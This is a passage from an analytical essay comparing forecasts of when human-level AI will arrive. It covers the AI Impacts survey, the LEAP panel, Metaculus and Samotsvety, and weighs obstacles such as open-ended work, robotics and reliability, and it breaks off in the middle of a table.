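Some forecasting researchers instead favor taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme answers more weight than averaging the probabilities does. If one person gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1%, the ordinary average barely changes, but the geometric method gives about 1%. Adamczewski couldn't apply this method to the raw data because so many curves were practically at 0% or 100%, and a single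 answer of zero makes the whole result zero. When he capped the extremes, he found that the survey's published method roughly matches treating every answer below 10% as 10% and every answer above 90% as 90%. So a respondent who is almost certain that HLMI won't arrive by some date has little more influence on the published figure than one who merely thinks it unlikely.

### Twenty years or forty

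The form of the question matters about as much as anything in the calculation. These are some of the raw answers from 2023, before any curve fitting:

| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |
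| Chance of FAOL within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

People asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median answer of 20 years, or 2043. Those asked for probabilities at set years gave a median of only 30% at 20 years, and the median didn't reach 50% until 40 years, or 2063. The organizers assigned people to the two versions at random, so differing opinions between the groups are very unlikely to explain the 20-year gap. The fitted and averaged curves also differ by a factor of two.

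Asking for a year instead of a probability also led to earlier forecasts for other milestones. Half of the respondents asked for the chance of AI replacing retail salespeople by 2043 gave 50% or more. Of those asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named one before 2043.

Nobody knows why this happens. People without firm views may take cues from the numbers in the question. Someone asked about 10, 20 and 40 years may feel that it is sensible to give a low, a middling and a fairly high probability. Someone who has to name a year for a 90% chance is already imagining that HLMI will arrive, and 50 years sounds like a long time. If this is right, asking the same people about 5, 10 and 20 years would produce earlier dates.

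Grace and colleagues don't know which version of the question produces more accurate answers, so they give both equal weight. That is reasonable, but it makes 2047 a compromise between two groups who gave quite different answers. A larger survey would reduce random error but not the effect of the wording.

The same survey can support dates ranging from the 2040s to the next century, depending on whether the question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labor (FAOL), and whether respondents name years or give probabilities. When they name years, the median answer is 2043 for HLMI and 2093 for FAOL. When they give probabilities, the median is 2063 for HLMI, while the median chance of FAOL by 2073 is only 10%.

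### Every task before every occupation

The survey's forecasts for HLMI and FAOL are hard to reconcile. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI, or shortly after it. In the 2023 survey, researchers put FAOL 69 years after HLMI, and in both earlier surveys the gap was more than 60 years.

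Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ but suggest several possible reasons. The first is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people giving dates for FAOL may have allowed for wars or other disasters that would halt research. But this can't explain much of the gap unless they were extremely pessimistic. The average chance of FAOL reaches 20% in 2051, when the chance of HLMI is a little over 50%. For disruption alone to account for the difference, researchers would have to think there is about a 60% chance that a disaster will prevent full automation by then.

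People may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" and of desk work when they read "tasks", though the occupations they expected to be among the last automated are some evidence against this. Computer and mathematical work had the most answers, with 91, followed by science with 77, health care with 56 and management with 49.

A better explanation may be that going through particular jobs makes full automation seem harder. People can easily agree that machines will one day do everything, until they picture a surgeon at work and try to think of the job that machines will find most difficult. The answers about AI researchers' own job support this. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would be able to do it by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Yet the median chance of HLMI, which includes AI research, within ten years was 10%. So researchers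 thought AI was less likely to be able to do their own job by 2033 than to be able to do every task. They were more cautious when the question was more concrete, although some may simply think highly of their profession.

Or respondents may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and given a date for when machines will actually have taken over all jobs, which could easily be decades after it becomes feasible. In that case, 2116 would be a forecast about adoption and little evidence of when AGI will be possible.

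The HLMI question may have had the opposite problem, that people read it too loosely. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, pointed out that "every task" is a very high bar and isn't limited to intellectual tasks. A respondent with only a minute to answer may well have pictured an AI that is better than people at most things. If many did, 2047 is too early for HLMI as defined but could fairly summarize when they expected something more like AGI in the everyday sense.

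### The 85% who didn't answer

A response rate of 15% is normal for a survey of this size. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, and would predict about 10% for a survey sent to over 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. The results could still be biased if the people who didn't answer have different views, and AI Impacts has looked into this more carefully than most.

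About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so the questions themselves put few people off. AI Impacts also worried that people with a professional interest in AI risk might be more likely to take part, but only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median chance of human extinction or something similar, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that this kind of bias didn't distort the survey's risk figures, but weaker evidence for its dates, because people who agree on the danger can still disagree on the timing.

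The clearest known bias in the forecast dates makes them slightly too late. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, but people with that background were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher. If, hypothetically, they were half of those invited, they would be 42% of the respondents, and correcting for this would move the date about one year earlier.

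Some people refuse because they think the subject is silly, which would bias the result the other way. A tiny informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents declined for reasons related to their opinions. If all of them would have given HLMI no chance by 2047, and the other non-respondents think like the respondents, the average chance would be about 46% instead of 50%. Nobody can rule out larger differences when 85% of the answers are missing, but these known biases are small compared with the 20-year difference that comes from question wording.

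Who is invited to a survey may affect its results more than who replies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people who have chosen a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about it. But the invitation list includes only people who publish, so it leaves out researchers who spent the past year on secret work at OpenAI or Anthropic, and they seem to expect faster progress. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more skeptical of explosive growth than staff of the leading companies. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how large the difference is, or how far the staff were repeating what people around them believed.

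### What researchers' expertise is worth

AI researchers know the technology better than almost anyone else. They know which problems have resisted years of work and which recent results look better in a demonstration than they are. This knowledge should help them most in forecasting developments close to their own work over the next few years. When machines will be able to do everything also depends on robotics, chip production, investment and politics, which most respondents have no special knowledge of. Respondents had a median of five years' experience in their own area of AI, and the typical respondent was forecasting events several times further away than that.

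The surveyed researchers also have no known skill at forecasting, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, and experts in many fields have done badly at predicting events in them. The usual defense, that individual errors cancel out in a large group, holds only when the errors are independent. If the wording of a question pushes everyone in the same direction, the average shifts too, and the gap between 20 and 40 years shows that this happens here. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly a factor of a million depending on how they were asked.

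In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that AI experts' forecasts of the past 18 months were too slow, though better than those of superforecasters. This is another reason for caution about the experts' long-range dates. Those dates aren't necessarily too late by a similar proportion, but the finding makes it harder to argue that researchers know about obstacles that everyone else has missed.

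AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the survey's forecasts as rough estimates, useful mainly because people have to make decisions about AI anyway and have little better to go on. The forecasts also counter the idea that experts dismiss the whole subject, since the typical researcher in 2023 thought that machines able to do everything were a serious possibility within a few decades.

It is harder to tell whether researchers expected AI to speed up its own development. In all three surveys up to 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty years. About half thought there was at least an even chance that the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over research and makes progress more than ten times faster, was broadly correct. But these questions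 concern what happens after HLMI. Forecasters who expect AGI by 2027 or 2028 think the feedback starts earlier, once AI can do AI research, and leads to AGI.

Researchers in the survey gave even odds that AI would be able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper by 2042, 19 years after the survey and only five years before the survey's median date for HLMI. Subtracting one median from another is crude, especially when different people answered the two questions. Still, someone who accepts the five-year interval but expects AI to do such research by 2028 would get HLMI in about 2033. Much of the disagreement between this survey and the short forecasts may therefore be about when AI can do AI research, which is also where the evidence has changed most since 2023.

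## Expert panels and forecasting groups with medians from 2033 to 2050

AI researchers know their field but have no proven skill at forecasting. Three well-known forecasts come from groups that try to make up for this by including people with good forecasting records or by pooling the answers of a large crowd, but the medians are still far apart.

| Group | Date of the forecast | Event | 50% chance by |
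|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April to May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | About June 2026 | An AI meets four conditions, including a Turing test and a robotics test | February 2033 |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | An AI can pass a hard Turing test | 2041 |

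All of them are older than METR's November report on the speed-up at Anthropic.

### Who is on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and surveys it about once a month. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts, chosen as the sort of people policymakers would consult. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, lists 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry experts, 68 economists and 119 AI policy experts. The Institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency.

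In LEAP's first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, compared with about 15 minutes for researchers taking the AI Impacts survey. LEAP's experts also wrote out their reasons.

The experts' profession makes little difference to their forecasts. The launch post compares the expert groups with one another on every question about AI progress, and only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) show a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists are no more skeptical than computer scientists, and people in the industry are no more optimistic than the rest. This seems to conflict with the interviews by Field and colleagues, in which staff of the leading AI companies expected faster progress than academics did. But only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel provides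 little evidence about the views of the people closest to the newest models.

### When a majority will agree that AGI exists

The panel's AGI forecast comes from its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires a commercial system to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a limited cost.

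The hardest part of this definition to meet is probably the word "every". An AI that outperformed nine out of ten lawyers, accountants and programmers would still not be AGI if it couldn't match a very good diplomat. But the comparison is with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the AI doesn't have to keep up with people who get better by using AI. A footnote in the Institute's post describes AGI differently, as a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard for each task, but it allows some exceptions.

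The Institute asked when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists, rather than when it will exist. The experts' median probability that this happens before 2100 was 80%, and their median year, if it happens, was 2050. The superforecasters' medians were 80% and 2047.

A majority could agree late, because someone would first have to check a great many occupations, or too early, if people were impressed by a new model before anyone had tested it properly. The Institute plans to run the panel only until 2028, so most of the forecast concerns a vote that may never take place. Panelists probably took the question to be when informed people will accept that AGI is here.

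### Removing the condition

To compare LEAP's dates with forecasts that don't assume AGI arrives this century, we have to take the 80% into account:

chance by a given year = chance before 2100 × chance by that year, if it happens before 2100

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Without that condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | About 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | About 40% |
| 2057 | 62.5% | About 50% |
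| 2065 | 75% | About 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The row for 2057 assumes that the probability between 2050 and 2065 is spread evenly. The same calculation gives about 40% by 2047 for the superforecasters. If their answers are spread out like the experts', their probability reaches 50% around 2054.

These figures are approximate because each is the product of the medians of two separate answers. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 50%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 70%, 50% and 20%. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. If the panelists rank in the same order on both answers, their unconditional chances of AGI by 2050 are 66.5%, 40% and 10%, so the median is also 40%. Other pairings of the same answers give medians from 25% to 47.5%. People who think AGI is likely this century probably tend to expect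 it sooner too, so the error is probably small.

### What else the panel expects

The experts look less conservative on another question in the same wave. The Institute asked how large AI's impact will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI will be a "technology of the millennium", like agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will be even more important, comparable to the rise of humans. That adds up to 35%, but the table above implies only about a 22% chance that most of the panel will agree by 2040 that AGI exists. Part of the difference may come from comparing an average with medians. Some experts may also think that AI could have that much impact without meeting a definition of AGI that covers every non-physical occupation.

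The panel had also come to expect a larger impact. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered the question about impact nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on the ten-point scale, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

The long wait for AGI is harder to reconcile with the panel's forecast for METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI can complete. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 a model would manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success, and the median superforecaster said 2028. At the four-month doubling time that Daniel Kokotajlo used in April, an eight-hour horizon grows to a full working year in 32 months. An expert who accepts that rate would expect year-long software tasks by about 2033, long before the 2050 date for AGI. So the typical expert must think either that the horizon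 will grow much more slowly, or that success at long software tasks is weak evidence about other jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that the panel has tended to underestimate benchmark scores, which is some reason to doubt the first explanation but not much reason to doubt the second.

### The dispute over the progress scenarios

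LEAP's first wave described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The Institute originally reported, wrongly, that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. This was LEAP's best-known result before the AGI forecast, and newspapers and readers could easily take it as a forecast of something like AGI by 2030.

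But the Institute had asked panelists to predict what percentage of LEAP's members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Yarrow Bouchard spotted the problem, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal explained why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. For example, a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

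Adapting titotal's numbers, suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The average share to expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

So this expert should answer 36%, not 23%, because the Institute scores answers by their squared error, which rewards giving the average. The best answer would be different under a different scoring rule. An expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

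Few panelists probably did this calculation in the middle of a long survey. The scenarios took up more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted answering as if the question were about probability. Others presumably did the same, so nobody knows what mixture of beliefs the 23% represents.

The Institute accepted the criticism and corrected the report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world is closest to the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended the design by arguing that a forecast of the panel's votes can be scored in 2030, whereas people may still disagree then about whether progress was "really" rapid. He also pointed out that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. Both points are fair, and titotal conceded them, but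 rewording the report doesn't change how respondents understood the question.

Bouchard also complained that the "slow" scenario wasn't slow. In that scenario, robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, while Metaculus users didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Panelists who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the closest match, but a list whose slowest option includes capable robots may have made fast progress seem normal. If so, the panel's answers overstate how fast its members expect AI to improve.

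The AGI question avoids the worst of these problems because it asks for the probability of a majority, not the size of the vote. The answers still mix forecasters' beliefs about AI with their beliefs about the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute has also kept using scenarios. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), forecasters estimate risks assuming that a particular scenario comes true, so they don't have to predict anyone's vote.

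### Metaculus and its four conditions

Metaculus is a forecasting website that combines its users' predictions. About 1,900 users have forecast when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Around June 2026 their median was February 2033, and the middle half of the probability ran from March 2029 to June 2041.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* requires the system to meet four conditions. These include passing a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine by asking difficult questions chosen to favor the human participants. The system also has to show high competency in a diverse range of fields and, given a suitable robot body and written instructions, assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, a racing car. The Turing test and the model car each require only one successful demonstration.

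80,000 Hours criticizes this definition as too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI. A system that could do any office job might fail because it couldn't assemble the car. 80,000 Hours also considers the definition too loose because it leaves out long projects and original scientific ideas, so a system might pass every test and still be unable to do most remote jobs. LEAP's definition, by contrast, ignores physical work and covers every kind of office work.

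Metaculus has a second question, about "weakly general" AI, with easier conditions. The conditions include a less demanding Turing test, a good score on the mathematics part of the SAT (an American college entrance exam) and finishing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The median for that question was 23 June 2028, more than four and a half years earlier than the median for the first question. Robotics may explain much of the difference, since users expected a reliable household robot at about the same time as general AI.

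The forecast for general AI has moved a long way since 2020:

| Date of the forecast | Median |
|---|---|
| 2020 | About 50 years away |
| Early 2023 | 2039 |
| February 2026 | 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 |
| About June 2026 | February 2033 |

The 2023 figure is from the research group Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts, and the March 2026 figure is from a copy of the question saved by Longterm Wiki. The median has not moved steadily in one direction. Over the year to February 2026, it moved two years later. The date for a 25% chance also moved two years later, to 2029.

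In 2020, the Metaculus forecast for AGI was around 2070. It is now 2033, nearly four decades earlier. Forecasters ought to change their minds when models improve as much as they did in those years, but the size of the change means that a crowd of interested and often skillful people had very little idea six years ago of what it would think today. The 2033 date could easily move by another decade.

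### Samotsvety's forecast from January 2023

Eight members of Samotsvety gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving within about three years and a 50% chance of arriving by 2041. Their forecast therefore includes both the early and late dates that newspapers usually present as opposing views.

Samotsvety defined AGI by a Turing test in which the AI competes with people who have better general knowledge than 95% of the population and can consult experts. To pass, it must convince at least half of the judges that it is more human than at least a third of the human competitors. The forecasters also agreed to follow the spirit of the definition so that no forecast would depend on a technicality.

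They agreed closely about the near future and hardly at all about the distant one:

| | Earliest answer | Average | Latest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
| 50% chance by | 2034 | 2041 | 2060 |
| 90% chance by (six forecasters) | 2075 | 2164 | 2250 |

On average, the group gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. That is about five percentage points for each year from 2027 to 2030 and fewer than two for each year of the following two decades. The group's median was in the 2040s, even though it gave each year of that decade a lower chance than each year from 2027 to 2030.

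If 2026 ends without AGI, that alone moves the median from 2041 to about 2044. Much else has also changed. Eli Lifland, whom 80,000 Hours describes as one of Samotsvety's leaders, now thinks AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. His view doesn't necessarily represent the group's, but it is a good reason not to quote 2041 as the group's current forecast.

In its previous public forecast, in 2022, the group had given AGI a 32% chance of arriving by late 2042. Its estimate for roughly the same date rose by almost 20 points within months. The forecasters attributed the rise to more time spent thinking about the question, experience with the latest AI systems, and news such as Microsoft's talks about investing more in OpenAI. They also thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely if there were no conflict over Taiwan, though they were very unsure about this.

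### Why skilled forecasters differ by 17 years

Metaculus's 2033 is more fairly compared with the LEAP experts' 2057 than with their 2050, because the 2050 figure assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100 and the Metaculus question doesn't. This makes the gap between the two forecasts 24 years rather than 17.

Median dates can exaggerate a disagreement between forecasters whose probabilities are similar. Samotsvety's members had medians up to 26 years apart, but they all put the chance of AGI by 2050 between 44% and 75%. Metaculus and LEAP differ widely in their probabilities too. Metaculus users give their event a 75% chance by the middle of 2041, while LEAP's experts give theirs roughly 25%. Either the groups are forecasting very different events or they have very different expectations about AI.

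The Samotsvety and Metaculus forecasts differ mostly because they date from different times. In early 2023 they were almost identical. Epoch AI's comparison lists Metaculus at 29% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 83% by 2100, each within two percentage points of Samotsvety's figure. Metaculus users have kept updating since then, while Samotsvety's forecast comes from a single meeting. But LEAP's panelists and Metaculus users answered within about two months of each other, so timing can't explain the gap between those two groups.

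Some of the gap between LEAP and Metaculus must come from the definitions. The medians of the two Metaculus questions are more than four years apart, so changing the conditions can clearly move a forecast by several years even on the same website. LEAP's event is probably harder to meet, because no short series of tests could establish that an AI outperforms good professionals in every office job, and most of the panel then has to agree that it does. Nobody has put LEAP's question to Metaculus users, so it is unknown whether the difference in definitions accounts for five years or twenty.

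The groups also attract different people. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and 80,000 Hours thinks those who answer the AGI question are unusually interested in AI. Samotsvety raised the same concern about its own members. The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, asks every superforecaster on its panel about AGI, whether or not the subject interests them.

A comparison from 2022 suggests that this matters a lot. That year, 33 superforecasters in another study by the Institute, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048. A few months later, Samotsvety gave it a 25% chance by about 2029. According to 80,000 Hours, both groups had strong forecasting records and used much the same definition of AGI as Metaculus. The release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts explains some of the difference, as Samotsvety's own quick revision shows, but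 even before that revision Samotsvety had given a higher chance by an earlier date than the superforecasters.

People who follow AI closely may be better informed, or they may be interested in AI because they already expected it to arrive soon. The two groups may also reason differently. Samotsvety reported that some of its members still gave weight to Laplace's law, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. If an event hasn't occurred in n years of trying, the rule gives

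chance within the next m years = m / (n + m + 1)

Researchers began trying to build AI in about 1956, 67 years before the start of 2023. Given that history, the rule puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2050 at 29% and doesn't reach 50% until 2090. It doesn't take ChatGPT, chips or investment into account. A similar but more elaborate method, which Epoch AI lists as "semi-informative priors", gives only 11% by 2050. Samotsvety's members had mostly moved from such rules to thinking through how AI would progress year by year, and arrived at 63% this way. A forecaster who weights the two approaches equally would get a probability between their results. A good record on elections or wars doesn't show how much weight each approach deserves.

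Those records are also mostly short. Samotsvety notes that its own record comes mainly from questions settled within 12 months. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, less than three years after the tournament. Evidence about longer forecasts is rare because it takes decades to collect. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997, but these were about things that change slowly, unlike AI. None of these groups has yet shown that it can forecast a technology like AI 10 or 25 years ahead.

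## The argument that general ability will take decades

A median date around 2050 implies that AI will need decades to gain the abilities it still lacks. The people who make the best case for this accept that progress in 2026 was fast. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called advanced AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They are starting a research organization because they think people and institutions will change much more slowly than the technology. The four theses they set out for the organization don't include a date for AGI.

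Other doubters do give probabilities, and these aren't close to zero. Ege Erdil, for example, sees a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029.

An obstacle has to take a very long time to solve to justify a date like 2050. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2030, a problem that takes three years to solve delays it only to 2033. Many of the obstacles below are real but may take only about that long to solve.

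### Work that a computer can't grade

AI has improved fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as proofs and programs that have to pass tests. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones, where nobody can specify a good answer in advance. Their project CRUX tests AI agents on long, messy work. In one test the agents wrote AI research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. This result casts some doubt on forecasts of AGI by 2028, most of which assume that AI will take over AI research first.

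But AI can improve quickly at open-ended tasks even while the gap between them and checkable tasks grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI's success rate rises in a year from 50% to 90% on checkable tasks and from 10% to 30% on open-ended ones. The gap has grown from 40 points to 60, but the success rate on open-ended tasks has tripled. To predict a date, we need to know how fast AI is improving on open-ended tasks. There are few measurements of this apart from METR's ratings of how well models design evaluations, which improved within a year. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly. If reviewers start accepting the papers, this argument for long dates will be much weaker.

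Programming is a closer comparison because people can assign the same kind of work with or without full instructions. In one task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a widely used coding test, the AI has to write a faster version of a library for analyzing networks. The instructions list features the AI can leave out, describe the hidden tests and specify how much faster the result has to be, which is more detail than a colleague would usually give.

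Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether AI can work out what a request leaves unsaid. More than 20 developers of open-source software each spent over 40 hours per task writing problems from projects they maintain. A prompt might describe a bug in one place when the same bug also exists in another, and a thorough programmer would fix both. The new version has larger tasks and stricter criteria than the previous one, and every model scores lower on it:

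| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 20% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 40% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 45% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 48% |

The two best models lost about a fifth of their scores, while the other three lost between 40% and 50%. The best models therefore handle vaguer and larger assignments much better than models that scored only slightly lower on the easier test. Two weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for its new Claude Fable 5.2.

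The 49.1% score is a weighted total of points on a checklist, with zero for any change that fails an essential requirement, so it isn't the share of changes that a project's maintainers would accept. If 60 out of 100 changes met the essential requirements and earned 82% of the points on average, the score would be about 49%. Since no change can earn more than 100%, at least 49% of Fable's changes must have met the essential requirements, and the true share is probably higher. Still, a company couldn't dismiss its programmers if about half of the AI's work needed to be redone. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, has no obvious reason to exaggerate how often agents need help, though a hard benchmark does attract attention.

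People who expect AGI soon can point out that FrontierCode partly undermines the argument it is used to support. The developers turned their judgment into criteria, and Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes how unit tests, rubrics and new kinds of automatic checks apply them. Companies can also train AI on tasks they can grade. At $200 an hour, a thousand tasks that take 40 hours each would cost $8 million, a small sum for companies that plan to spend hundreds of billions on computing. So it is hard to see why AI should need decades to learn to meet unstated requirements in software.

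Other work is harder to turn into a checklist. An expert with 40 hours to spare can say what a good bug fix looks like, but can't establish whether a company chose the right strategy or a scientist the right research program, because the answer may not be known for ten years. AI could take a very long time to learn such work if it has to learn mainly from outcomes, but it might not if judgment carries over from work that gives quick feedback, as it seems to in people to some extent. This is the part of the argument about open-ended work that could justify a date like 2050, and nobody has good evidence on it yet.

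### Robots

Robots are well behind software, which matters for forecasts of HLMI, full automation of labor and Metaculus's general AI, because all three require better robots. TED-AI and LEAP's AGI concern mental work, so they could be achieved without them.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid and ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practiced each task five times and then made ten scored attempts in rooms it hadn't seen. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal, but in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks. Every other model also walked to its goal every time. All the models together got five dishes into the dishwasher rack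 in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

Google DeepMind reported a much higher success rate, 96%, for a real humanoid that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines. The two results are compatible because the simulated tasks varied far more than work on a production line, where the same kind of object appears in roughly the same place all day and engineers can prepare the robot for it. A robot that works in a factory may therefore be a long way from being able to clean an unfamiliar house, which is one of the jobs included in "every task."

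Scores also depend on how people connect the model to the robot. Before the November tests, Anthropic had found that language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised software that could already move the robot.

People who expect short timelines reply that robotics has suddenly started to improve very fast. The robotics company XDOF has a test called Ember-0, in which a real two-armed robot attempts each of 16 tasks 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts on average, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier valid trials. XDOF expects models to master the whole test soon.

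Robotics specialists have been surprised as well. The designer of a set of challenges for humanoid robots admits in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he "wildly underestimated what's possible". He had thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras. General-purpose models have also proved useful in robotics. Williams (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that OpenAI released Astra mainly for computer work, and within days one of the company's robotics staff had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm.

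*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, tries to measure the acceleration. It ranks systems by their odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. The leader's odds against a fixed older system doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September. The best language model now fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks in one test with real robots. After another year, it would complete nine in ten at the faster pace, or about a quarter at the older pace.

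The faster pace rests on very little data. The leader's odds rose about ninefold in three months, but they rose roughly fivefold in eight days of that period, when Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra appeared. Models built for robots are still improving at the older pace. The newest general models are much better with robots than their coding scores predict, so Playground suspects that AI companies have begun to train them for robot use. If so, some of the jump may be a one-time gain from training on a neglected subject, but some of the earlier lag also came from that neglect.

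HLMI also requires machines to be cheaper than people. On that real-robot test, the best language model takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 per completed task. Playground's optimistic projection for next year is 3 minutes and $12. A person paid $30 an hour who took 3 minutes would cost $1.50, an eighth as much. The projection includes only a lower failure rate, so lower prices for using the models would narrow the gap further.

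Physical work could easily delay HLMI by several years beyond TED-AI, and by more if the remaining tasks are as hard to automate as laundry. A delay of decades has been harder to defend since the autumn of 2026, because it would require the recent gains to stop well short of ordinary human skill.

### Reliability over weeks and months

A success rate that looks good in a test can be too low for real work. If the robot at Mercedes-Benz handled one part a minute with 96% success, it would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. Office work has the same problem. Someone who completes each day's work correctly 99% of the time has only an 8% chance of getting through 250 working days without a mistake.

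People make mistakes too, but they usually notice and repair them. If an AI with a 99% success rate noticed and repaired nine out of ten mistakes, its effective success rate would be 99.9%, and its chance of a year without an uncorrected mistake would rise from 8% to 78%. Reliability therefore depends heavily on how well models check their own work, which is difficult when nobody has said exactly what the result should be.

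METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how long greater reliability might take. In May METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% success. When the Forecasting Research Institute had begun surveying its panel less than three weeks earlier, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR's success curve also implies horizons for higher success rates. If b, the steepness of the curve, is 1, they are:

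| Success rate | Longest task for Mythos Preview | Extra wait, if horizons double every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | – |
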